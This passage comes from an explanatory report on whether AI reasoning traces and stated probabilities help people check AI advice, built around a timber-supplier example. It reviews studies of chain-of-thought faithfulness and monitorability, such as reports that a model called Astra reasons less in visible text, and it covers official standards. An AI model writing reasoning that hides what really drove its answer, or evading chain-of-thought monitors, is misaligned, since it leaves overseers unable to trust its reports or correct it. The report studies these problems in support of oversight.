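In faithful reasoning, words about the question's context remained prominent, and words about checking became more prominent towards the end. In unfaithful reasoning, words about the context became less prominent early on, and words about explaining and reporting became dominant.

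The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rates for faithful and unfaithful reasoning. Guessing would score 0.5. Over five sets of questions, VERITAS averaged 0.749 for Qwen3, compared with 0.655 for the best competing method. For Llama 3.1, the averages were 0.737 and 0.644. A language model that read only the text of Qwen3's reasoning scored between 0.44 and 0.67, so unfaithful reasoning is hard to recognise from the text alone.

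A detector with a score of 0.75 would still raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 chains of thought are unfaithful and the detector classifies 75% of each kind correctly. It would flag 15 of the unfaithful ones and 20 of the faithful ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. The method also needs the model's activations, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't receive.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

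Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that people shouldn't treat a chain of thought as an explanation of how a model reached its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) object to reading it as thought at all. Words such as "wait" or "let me check" make the text look like a record of somebody thinking, but they don't show that the model was doing what they describe.

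Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, share this scepticism and offer an account of what the text does instead. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think and add one word. The board carries the work forward, but most of the thinking never appears on it, and the person could use abbreviations that nobody else understands. A language model is in a similar position because the text is all that it carries from one token to the next. (Software often stores intermediate results to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text.)

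They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and each depend on all the earlier ones. A program that calculates 42 needs the 14, but the list doesn't show the formula. A different program could work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second. Another could add 10 to everything it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 before each calculation. Its final answer would be right, but anyone who read the list literally would misunderstand it.

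The example shows that text can help a model reach the right answer without describing how the model got there, but not that current models write in a private code. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models gave accurate answers after irrelevant reasoning, but researchers had specially trained those models to produce it. Levy and colleagues also say without qualification that reasoning text isn't a faithful explanation, though much of the evidence they cite shows only that it sometimes isn't.

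Intermediate results can also be useful to a reader without being an explanation. If the list contained 15 instead of 14, someone who knew the sequence could spot the mistake and would have good reason to doubt the final number. Similarly, the manager can check B's delivery record without knowing what the model did with it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to the sceptics in 2025 that reasoning is more informative when the task requires it. Anthropic said much the same about its own hint tests. This is because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to write down intermediate results if a problem needs more. Levy and colleagues support part of this argument, since they treat the text as the only way to carry work forward.

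The two sides are partly discussing different uses of displayed reasoning. Barez and colleagues ask whether the text explains the answer. METR asks whether an observer can learn something from it, such as whether a model is using information it shouldn't have, and an incomplete account may be enough for that. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommend monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, but warn that the opportunity to do so "may be fragile". They have less confidence in reasoning that an ordinary model writes on request, because training pushes that reasoning, like any other output, to look helpful and harmless.

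A current model can probably compare 11 out of 12 with 7 out of 12 without writing out its reasoning, but it might need to write it out to plan a year of orders from ten suppliers. METR's argument therefore gives the manager more reason to trust the reasoning behind the plan than the reasoning behind the simple choice of supplier, because the model is more likely to have needed it.

### How much models can do without written reasoning

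METR's argument weakens as models learn to do more without writing anything down. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought revealed much more than actions and final outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also reports that monitoring improved when researchers asked a model follow-up questions and gave the monitor its new reasoning.

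GPT-6 Astra did worse in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which describes "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the decline can't be due only to shorter outputs. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. (OpenAI's findings about deliberate evasion of monitoring come largely from tests that instructed the model to do it, so they say little about ordinary advice.)

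In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two properties that could make monitoring harder: how capable a model is without a chain of thought, and how well it can change what it writes in its reasoning, called controllability. The paper found that better basic training and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

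They measure the quality of basic training by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every one of those tokens a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers have always tried to reduce it, so the same progress that makes models more capable may also make their written reasoning less necessary.

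draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. The post also cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This allows more computation between one written word and the next. OpenAI's December finding that smaller models can be easier to monitor is consistent with the same concern.

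OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. A model that can answer without written reasoning may still rely on its reasoning when it writes some, just as someone who can add two numbers in her head may still rely on the figures she writes down. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication that summarised the study, the researchers caution that a model's ability to alter its reasoning isn't evidence of deliberate deception.

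Seeing a model's reasoning doesn't always help a reviewer judge its behaviour. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The reviewing model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's safety report doesn't give the number of records or explain why the reviewer did worse with the reasoning, so the result may be specific to this test.

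Training may reverse some of the trend. Jia and colleagues changed how models learn from their rewards, for example by preventing the answer from drawing directly on the question during each update. This made shortcuts more visible in the chain of thought in models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an added training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it made the reasoning of other models more relevant to the final answer. Jia and colleagues call this informativeness sufficiency, but a model can write informative reasoning without using that reasoning to reach its answer.

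A simpler option for some users is a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor. It needs more computing power per answer, which matters to a company that handles millions of requests but may not matter to a manager who orders timber once a month.

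## Do people decide better when they see the reasoning?

Reasoning could help the manager choose a supplier even if it doesn't show how the model reached its recommendation. She might follow the steps, notice a wrong figure or a weak argument, and reject bad advice. But fluent reasons might also persuade her whether or not they are true, so that she accepts both good and bad advice more often. The largest experiments mostly support the second possibility, though reasoning does help under some conditions.

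As with stated probabilities, higher accuracy isn't enough to show that seeing the reasoning helps people decide better, because they can become more accurate just by accepting more advice from an AI that is usually right.

### Explanations before reasoning models

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies had found explanations improved decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team. They instead used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three sets of tasks. Working with the AI made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

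Explanations from language models seem to have the same effect. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that they increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions, according to a summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was visibly inconsistent.

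### Full reasoning, summaries and bare answers

In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people each answered ten logic questions like those on the US law school admission test, with help from an AI chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning and then pressed a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the models they used were right half the time.

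| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Participants' score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Score they thought they had | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust but did not raise scores. The comparison between people who saw summaries and people who didn't is the fairest in the study, because both groups used GPT-5. Each group had almost 190 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of summaries on scores runs from about −0.4 to +0.2 questions, so a large benefit is unlikely.

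The lower score with full reasoning is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so the researchers used a smaller open model for that group. The two models did equally well on the chosen questions, but the smaller one may have been worse at answering participants' follow-up questions. So the drop could be due to the model, the length of the reasoning or the extra button.

Reasoning also didn't help people recognise their own mistakes. Participants who saw only answers were 6.5 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they were right than when they were wrong. The gap was 6.2 points with summaries and 4.7 with full reasoning, and the differences between groups were not significant.

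Participants' descriptions of what they did suggest why. About 35% of those who saw the full reasoning mainly took their answers from the chatbot, while 21% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. Among those who saw summaries, 28% mainly took the chatbot's answers and 29% worked out their own first. Another 10% of the full-reasoning group found the text a burden, and one participant asked the model to "dumb it down".

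### Answers that people can't check themselves

Palod and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the explanation by giving people problems that were too hard for them. Their 125 participants had finished high school, and the problems came from India's engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1 were right, knowing that correct judgments earned a bonus. Four of the eight answers were right. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

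| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, whether or not the answers were correct. The table supports this for one-sided arguments but not for full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 42% with full reasoning and 47% with no explanation. On these figures, full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though they were still wrong 40%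 of the time.

Showing arguments on both sides gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers and the lowest false trust, 41%. Palod and colleagues compare this format to asking a reviewer for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The idea is promising, but the evidence is weak. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers is about one standard error, and the paper reports no significance tests with these results.

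Participants judged the AI's answers less accurately when they found its reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly when they rated the full reasoning as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, but accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly when they rated it as unhelpful.

### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

The manager may have heard that supplier B's only driver has just quit, which isn't in any file the model was given. Displayed reasoning should help here, because she can see that the model didn't account for the driver quitting.

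Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people decide better when they see an AI's reasoning. They had 752 people act as hiring managers. A formula determined which candidates were good hires, with weights of 1 for education, 1.2 for experience and 1.5 for personality fit. Participants first judged 20 candidates from their education and experience, then another 20 with a rating for personality fit as well. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had the personality rating, and the researchers told participants so. For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning, and then made a final decision.

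| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained with extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants with extra knowledge agreed with the AI about 4 percentage points more often when they saw its reasoning, even though they knew the AI lacked the most important fact about each candidate. Long reasoning had about the same effect as brief reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning leads people to use their own knowledge less.

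The crowding out was only partial, since every group became much more accurate with the extra knowledge. The last row may also exaggerate it, because the gain is accuracy on the second 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20, which shrinks if reasoning improves the earlier decisions. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information. Some of the 2 or 3 missing points may therefore reflect better early decisions rather than worse later ones. The higher agreement with an AI that participants knew lacked some information is clearer evidence of crowding out.

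### Noticing flaws in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people notice errors in an AI's explanation. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step explanation. The researchers had altered some explanations so that they skipped a necessary step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail.

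Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invention, but only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the flawless explanations, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the explanations the researchers examined from six AI models.

This matters because unfaithful reasoning typically misleads by leaving out something that influenced the answer. Park and colleagues removed steps that the argument needed, so an attentive reader could have found the gap. A reader would find it harder to notice that the managing director's preference was left out, because the argument about delivery records is complete without it.

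Participants who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as those who read a flawless explanation (4.08 versus 4.21 on a 7-point scale). Those who noticed a flaw agreed less (3.30). Noticing the flaw may have changed their minds, but people who disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for flaws.

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of those with confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious". In the statistical model, a confident tone multiplied the odds of reporting an error by 0.61 compared with a neutral one (a change in log-odds of −0.49). Agreement and trust barely changed with tone.

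Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. However, the three percentages appear to include flawless explanations, because they average 46%, far below the 58% average for the three kinds of flaw. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. The results show that people complain less about confident explanations, but they are weaker evidence that people miss more real errors in those explanations.

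Tone had a broader effect in a fact-checking study, *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its 68 participants each saw six answers with correct or flawed reasoning that ended with a statement of certainty, a statement of doubt or neither. They accepted 96% of the answers with a statement of certainty, 91% of those with neither and 84% of those with a statement of doubt. The statements also changed how much participants trusted the AI, whereas tone did not affect trust in Park and colleagues' study. This may be because each participant here saw all three versions and could compare them, while Park and colleagues showed each person only one.

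Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. That looks like successful error-catching, but a flaw in the reasoning need not make the answer wrong. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, and the flawed reasoning begins by placing Miami in California. A reader who rejects that answer has noticed a real error and made a worse decision. (The paper also claims that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning, but it had no group without access to reasoning.)

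### When a step is easier to check than the answer

Reasoning can help when it gives people something they can easily check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite two earlier papers on when explanations help. Fok and Weld (2024) argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people verify only when doing so takes little enough effort. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also considers the reward for checking, and says that explanations prevent blind acceptance if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

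The cost-loss rule also applies to checks. A check is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance that it reveals a wrong recommendation. Suppose choosing the wrong supplier would cost the manager $10,000. Comparing both suppliers from scratch costs $2,000 of her time and has a 10% chance of revealing a mistake, so it is worth only $1,000 and she should skip it. If the model cites B's delivery record, looking up that figure might cost $20 and have a 5% chance of revealing a mistake, which makes the check worth $500. Citing the record makes this worthwhile check possible, but it helps her only if she looks up the figure.

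Lim and colleagues found that plain step-by-step reasoning helped people check AI solutions for errors. They gave 50 people solutions from GPT-5 in six formats, having inserted an error into some of them. With plain steps, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time, compared with 60% for direct answers. They also wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions, compared with 12.5% for direct answers.

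More elaborate formats were often worse. When the solution began with a plan, participants located only 57% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19% of correct solutions, though they liked this format best overall. When the problem was broken into subproblems, they located 90.5% of the errors but raised false alarms most often (21%).

These percentages come from few responses, because only 50 people took part and each format contained an error for only some of them. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have found an error by comparing solutions. The manager normally has one set of reasons and no warning that it may contain a planted mistake.

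Making reasoning steps easier to check doesn't always help people judge the answer more accurately. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write self-contained steps, each with the information needed to verify it, and let users click to see which earlier steps it relied on. In an experiment with 80 people and four mathematics problems, participants found this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. However, they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary reasoning, a difference that was not significant. The new format made the text about three times as long, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

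In a smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust. Their accuracy was 29% higher with a language model's explanations than without, and their confidence rose by 25%. This is weak evidence because so few people took part. The gain could also come from persuasion if the explanations mostly supported right answers.

### Knowledge, evidence and the other side

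Whether readers can check a step also depends on what they know. In the entrance exam study, participants who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly without any explanation, so they hardly needed one. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time gained most from arguments on both sides, judging 64% correctly compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. They may have known enough to weigh an argument but not to produce the answer. The subgroups were small, though, and full reasoning also seemed to help people who said they couldn't solve the problem (59% compared with 47%).

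Expertise offers limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the other participants about 76%. With written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. Wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as labels, written reasons or highlighted text.

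One way to reduce persuasion is to show the evidence without the verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of an AI fact-checking assistant on claims the AI was unsure about. In one version, raters saw search results and, from the AI, only the evidence it had found. They were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% at baseline. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than at baseline (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). Other versions helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve.

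Another way is to have people answer the steps themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI had low confidence on 122 questions and got 46 of them right. Seeing its suggested answers made people much more accurate on those 46 but not meaningfully more accurate on the other 76. This imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. The manager could similarly ask the model which facts matter for choosing a supplier, then look them up before asking for its recommendation.

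### Useful reasoning need not be faithful

An argument can be sound and easy to check whether or not the model used it to reach its answer. In the entrance exam study, a different model wrote arguments for and against each answer after DeepSeek R1 had produced it, so they couldn't be a record of how R1 reached the answer. People who saw these arguments still judged the answers just as well as people who saw R1's own chain of thought.

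Readers can't rely on how informative an explanation seems to judge whether it describes how the AI reached its answer. Participants rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding the AI's process 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full chain of thought, even though the one-sided arguments were the least likely to describe that process.

A faithful chain of thought may be of little use if nobody can follow it. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared DeepSeek R1's chains of thought with summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and step-by-step solutions known to be correct. People found R1's chains of thought the least interpretable, the most mentally demanding and the most frustrating. A reader who gives up halfway through a chain of thought, even a faithful one, would learn less from it than from a short argument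 with two figures she can look up.

Checking the stated facts won't reveal what an argument leaves out, such as supplier A's newer warehouse. Asking the model for the best case for A might bring up the warehouse, whether or not the model considered it when it chose B.

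## What should be reported with a recommendation, and how can it be checked?

The manager can check an AI tool's reasons for a recommendation only if they include facts she can look up, and she can use a probability only if the tool also reports which event it refers to.

### A poor report and a better one

Suppose supplier A charges $50,000 for the timber and B charges $52,000. As before, a late delivery costs the firm $100,000 unless it has bought reserve stock for $20,000. This time nobody can visit B's yard before the manager has to decide. A poor report would be:

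> I recommend supplier B. I am 80% confident. B has an excellent delivery record and is clearly more dependable, so its slightly higher price is worth paying.

A better report of the same recommendation could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Order from B and don't buy reserve stock |
| Options, with average cost above A's price | B without reserve stock: $17,000; A with reserve stock: $20,000; B with reserve stock: $22,000; A without reserve stock: $40,000 |
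| Event and deadline | "Late" means that any part of the order arrives after 5 p.m. on 1 March |
| Probability of late delivery | 15% for B, 40% for A |
| Source of the probability | Average of ten separate requests to the model; answers for B ranged from 10% to 20% |
| Track record | Of 60 past orders with a stated chance of 10–20%, 9 came late (15%) |
| What would change the advice | A chance of late delivery above 18% for B, or a price difference above $5,000 |
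| Facts to check | B delivered 11 of its last 12 orders on time and A delivered 7 of 12 (see the delivery log) |
| Missing information | B's current stock, drivers and other commitments |

The poor report treats the decision as a choice between A and B. Once reserve stock is an option, B's closest rival is A with reserve stock, which costs $20,000 more than A's price whether or not the timber is late. If p is B's chance of late delivery, ordering from B without reserve stock is cheaper when

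2,000 + 100,000 × p < 20,000, or p < 18%.

The manager's threshold for choosing B is therefore 18%. If reserve stock weren't available, she would compare B with A, which averages $40,000, and the threshold would be 38%.

The track record shows how close the decision is. With 60 past orders, the standard error of the 15% is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above the 18% threshold. But a mistake this close to the threshold costs little: if the true rate were 20%, ordering from B would cost an average of $22,000 instead of $20,000.

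The model can draft the options, the facts and the premises. It shouldn't supply its own track record, because it normally has no access to one and might invent it. The organisation's software should use its own records to fill in the track record row and the row on how the probability was obtained.

Even the better report doesn't show how the model arrived at B. The manager can check every row and still miss a consideration that the model left out, so an organisation that regularly uses such a tool needs to test it across many recommendations.

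### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

The organisation can record each stated probability before anyone knows the outcome, along with the exact event, the deadline, the version of the model and the wording of the request. Suppose its log contains 100 forecasts of 80%. If they are calibrated, about 80 should come true, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

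Any result from 72% to 88% is therefore consistent with good calibration, while 65% would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 400 forecasts.

Someone who orders timber once a month would need more than eight years to collect 100 forecasts of any kind. She could combine them with forecasts for other purchases, but then errors in opposite directions might cancel out. The formula also holds only if the forecasts are independent, but a single storm can delay twenty orders.

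An old record may not describe the current system. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data diverged from their training data. When a developer replaces a language model with a new version, the organisation should start a new record.

The log will miss some outcomes, because the manager learns whether B delivers on time only if she orders from B. Her response to a forecast can also change the outcome. If she phones the supplier every day because of a forecast 40% chance of late delivery, and the timber then arrives on time, the forecast will look too pessimistic. So she should log what she did as well as what happened.

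This test doesn't measure discrimination, so the organisation should calculate the Brier score too. Neither result shows whether the displayed reasoning is faithful.

Staff can also spot-check the facts the model cites. If they look up 50 randomly chosen facts and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

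### Changing a detail that shouldn't matter

The organisation can look for unmentioned influences by running a small hint test on its own kind of question. It can repeat a question with one irrelevant detail changed, such as listing the suppliers in the opposite order or adding that the managing director likes A.

The model's answers vary by chance, so each version needs repeated runs. Suppose the model recommends B in 19 of 20 runs of the original question, but in only 14 of 20 with the remark about the director. The difference is 25 percentage points, and its standard error is

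√(0.95 × 0.05 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.11, or 11 points.

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. If the reasoning in the runs that chose A never mentions the director, it has probably left out something that influenced the advice. A change from 16 runs to 14 would be weak evidence of any influence.

Staff should also change something that ought to matter, for example by reducing B's record to 3 of 12 orders on time. If the model still recommends B as often as before, the delivery record probably isn't the reason for its advice, even if the reasoning cites it.

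These tests cover only the details that somebody thought to change. People may also disagree about which details are irrelevant, since a director who has dealt with both suppliers for years may know something that isn't in the delivery log. Editing the model's written reasoning and asking it to answer again can't test steps the model never wrote down, according to Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that summarises research on unfaithful reasoning.

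### Comparing the advice with the number

The manager can check with a calculator whether the advice follows from the stated probability and costs. In the better report it does, because 15% is below 18%. If it didn't, this check couldn't show whether the probability or the advice was wrong.

A model that has already chosen an option can write a probability that makes that option look right, so agreement between the probability and the recommendation isn't strong evidence that the probability is sound. To make this less likely, the organisation can ask for the probability in a separate conversation that mentions neither the costs nor the recommendation, and then use it to calculate the cheapest option in a spreadsheet.

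This arrangement also solves part of the faithfulness problem. If the spreadsheet recommends B because 15% is below 18%, that comparison is the actual reason, and anyone can confirm it. The manager still doesn't know how the model produced the 15%, but she can compare its forecasts with outcomes.

### Recording the person's judgement first

Hughes and colleagues warn that decision-makers may give too much weight to the first thing an AI system tells them, a tendency called anchoring. In their example, an AI-based report predicts an imminent attack and still influences officials after human analysts judge the risk to be lower. To guard against this, the manager can write down her own choice and probability before she opens the AI's report.

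The organisation can then see when she changed her mind and whether she was right to. It can also compare the Brier scores of her first and final probabilities. If her score improves from 0.20 to 0.16 over many orders, the advice probably made her forecasts better.

That comparison doesn't show whether the stated probability or the reasoning helped, because the bare recommendation might have helped just as much. To find out, the organisation could show the full report for a random half of decisions and the bare recommendation for the rest. Suppose people choose correctly 70% of the time with the bare recommendation and 80% with the full report. The organisation would need about 290 decisions in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A bank could make that many loan decisions in days, but the furniture maker will never make enough decisions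 for this test.

Recording a first judgement takes time, which rules it out in emergencies. It may also make people more critical of the advice, so the results may not apply to colleagues who skip this step.

### What official standards require

Four documents address what a decision-maker should receive. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), governs the work of US intelligence analysts. The report by Hughes and colleagues makes recommendations on behalf of CETaS, a security research centre at the UK's Alan Turing Institute. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers software that helps doctors decide, and the European Union's AI Act covers a range of "high-risk" uses.

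| Standard | Probability | Reasons | Faithful account of the AI's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | Yes, usually in words with fixed ranges | Yes | No test for AI, but analysts should identify the basis of their judgements |
| CETaS report | A confidence rating for the AI system | Limitations, with technical detail on request | No |
| FDA guidance | No | Yes, if the software is to avoid regulation as a device | Recommends showing how the software applied its logic, but sets no test |
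| EU AI Act | No | Yes, for some decisions that affect people | No explicit test |

**ICD 203** is the closest of these to the better report above. Under the directive, analysts should state how likely an event is and explain the causes of their uncertainty. They should also separate information from assumptions, assess alternatives and, where appropriate, identify developments that would change their judgement. The directive defines phrases as percentage ranges, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely" and 20–45% for "unlikely". These definitions reduce misunderstanding, but "very unlikely" wouldn't settle the manager's decision, because its range includes probabilities on both sides of her 18% threshold.

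The directive also distinguishes likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the strength of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst may not combine a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence. This rule is meant to prevent the kind of ambiguity found in "I am 80% confident", which could refer to either. But according to the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of the directive didn't define confidence levels, and agencies used them inconsistently.

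ICD 203 is written for human analysts. A separate directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, defers to it on analytic bias. Analysts can explain what they relied on, as far as they are aware of it. But if they copy a model's displayed reasoning into a report, they can't vouch that it led to the model's answer.

**The CETaS report** proposes a simpler summary for senior officials. Analysts would reduce an AI system's technical measures to accuracy and historical consistency, then combine those two into a single "statistical confidence" rating. One rating is easy to read, but an official can't tell from it whether the system is inaccurate or merely inconsistent. The rating also describes only the system, so the official would still need a probability that the event will happen. The analyst would consider the rating when choosing a phrase for that probability.

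Hughes and colleagues also recommend layered reports, with a plain summary for everyone and technical details for those who ask. They showed 16 senior officials made-up AI findings about election security. The officials examined these findings more critically than they usually would other intelligence, and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. Those with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and one participant felt unable to decide because they knew "so little about AI". The exercise was small and took place in early 2024, and officials who have since become used to AI may react differently.

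**The FDA guidance** sets out when software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a professional's decision rather than direct it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

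To help developers meet the last criterion, the FDA guidance recommends describing the method and its data in plain language, reporting the results of validation studies, and telling the professional what is known and unknown about the patient. It also recommends putting the most relevant information first and not overloading the reader. Developers may use another approach if it enables independent review (*2026 FDA Guidance*, a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, 2026).

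The guidance doesn't require a probability. The 2022 version counted a risk score for a particular disease against an exemption, but FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports that the FDA deleted that statement in 2026. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from information such as weight and blood pressure, if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA will regulate the same software if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the prediction.

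Reviewing the basis for a recommendation is easiest when software matches a patient's details to a published guideline, because the guideline is then the actual reason for the advice. A language model could cite the same guideline for a recommendation it reached some other way. A doctor could confirm that the guideline supports the treatment, but not that the model relied on it.

The guidance doesn't resolve this. It lists AI among the methods that developers might describe, but it doesn't explain how a medical chatbot could meet the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) exaggerates when it calls the guidance silent on AI. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. That paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no current requirements (National Law Review, *FDA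 Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

**The EU AI Act** classes uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, but an ordinary timber order wouldn't qualify. Under Article 13, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can override the system and who know that users tend to rely too much on automated output.

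Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's income and an AI-generated credit score. The applicant would then know how the bank used the score, but not how the system calculated it.

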